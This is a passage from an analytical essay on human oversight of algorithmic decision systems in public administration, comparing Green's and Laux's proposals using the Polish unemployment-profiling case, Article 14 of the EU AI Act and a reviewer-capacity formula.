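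Martínez Cristóbal (2026) describes in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* how fear of blame can also discourage officials from objecting. If an official releases a prisoner against the software's advice and the prisoner commits a crime, she has to defend her choice alone. If she follows the advice and it is wrong, her superiors can treat the mistake as a normal statistical error. Cautious officials will therefore agree with the software even when they have doubts.

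That explanation fits the fears reported among Polish counsellors. Martínez Cristóbal also concludes that Article 14's requirement fails in practice in Spain, but the requirement does not yet apply to high-risk systems, and the evidence consists of laws, audits and institutional documents. Such evidence can support a warning about the future without establishing how often Spanish officials would catch errors under Article 14.

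Green instead proposes making institutions responsible for showing that oversight works. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight is effective. It would then have to let the public examine that justification, and could adopt the system only after democratic approval. Under this proposal, the Catalan prisons would test validators on old cases before relying on them, rather than assume that a trained psychologist will notice a bad score.

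The end of the Polish system gives this proposal some support. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a digital-rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, obtained them through the courts. According to AlgorithmWatch, the national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the human-rights commissioner took it to the constitutional court, which ruled against it in 2018. The government then abolished it. These institutions ended a system in which counsellors had changed only one profile in 170, but it took them about five years, and the court objected to how the government had authorised the use of personal data, not to the accuracy of the profiles.

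### Replies to Green

Johann Laux (2024) accepts much of Green's evidence in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* but draws a different conclusion. Democracies have never assumed that officials are reliable, so they limit terms of office, divide powers, publish decisions and let courts overturn those decisions. Laux proposes treating the people who oversee AI with the same organised distrust, for example by making them justify their decisions, giving them temporary mandates and having several people decide together.

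Laux also distinguishes overseers who help make a decision from those who correct it afterwards. A hotline worker who must decide whether to send someone to a family's home is in the first group, and needs time and her own sources of information. An inspector who later reviews a sample of cases is in the second, and needs independence from the people whose work she checks. Article 14 gives little guidance on how to meet either set of needs.

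Green and Laux reach different conclusions, but both want institutions to stop assuming that reviewers are competent. They differ mainly on what should happen before there is good evidence that oversight works. Green would not let an agency use an algorithm until it can show that its oversight works, while Laux would design the oversight on the expectation that people will fail. Green's rule is safer if the old procedure is tolerable, but less attractive if unaided officials are doing serious harm and testing the new system would take years.

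Laux's safeguards also need testing. Rotating reviewers regularly, for example, could stop them from becoming complacent, but it could also remove them just as they learn where the system fails.

Another objection is that Green may be too pessimistic about people. In Allegheny County, workers prevented the increase in racial disparity that full automation would have caused. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports Dutch experiments in which people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. But people who defer equally to both may still miss most of the algorithm's errors. The Allegheny workers could also consult callers and case files, which many reviewers lack.

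Green's critics can also argue that there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Someone the state has refused to help may want to explain that her circumstances have changed, and an official can listen and act on what she says. This is a good argument for a right to be heard, but a weaker one for the Polish procedure, in which people could not see the answers the counsellor had ticked and some never learned that they had a profile.

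Officials also need enough time for either purpose. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L the time each needs and C the reviewers' total available time. An office with 40 hours of reviewing time a week can handle 120 cases if a proper review takes 20 minutes. With 480 cases, reviewers get five minutes for each, about as long as the average Polish interview. Naito's formula is a theoretical limit and doesn't show that 20 minutes would be enough to catch the errors. An agency could test this by giving reviewers different amounts of time on cases with known faults, then work out how many reviewers it needs to provide the human oversight it has promised.
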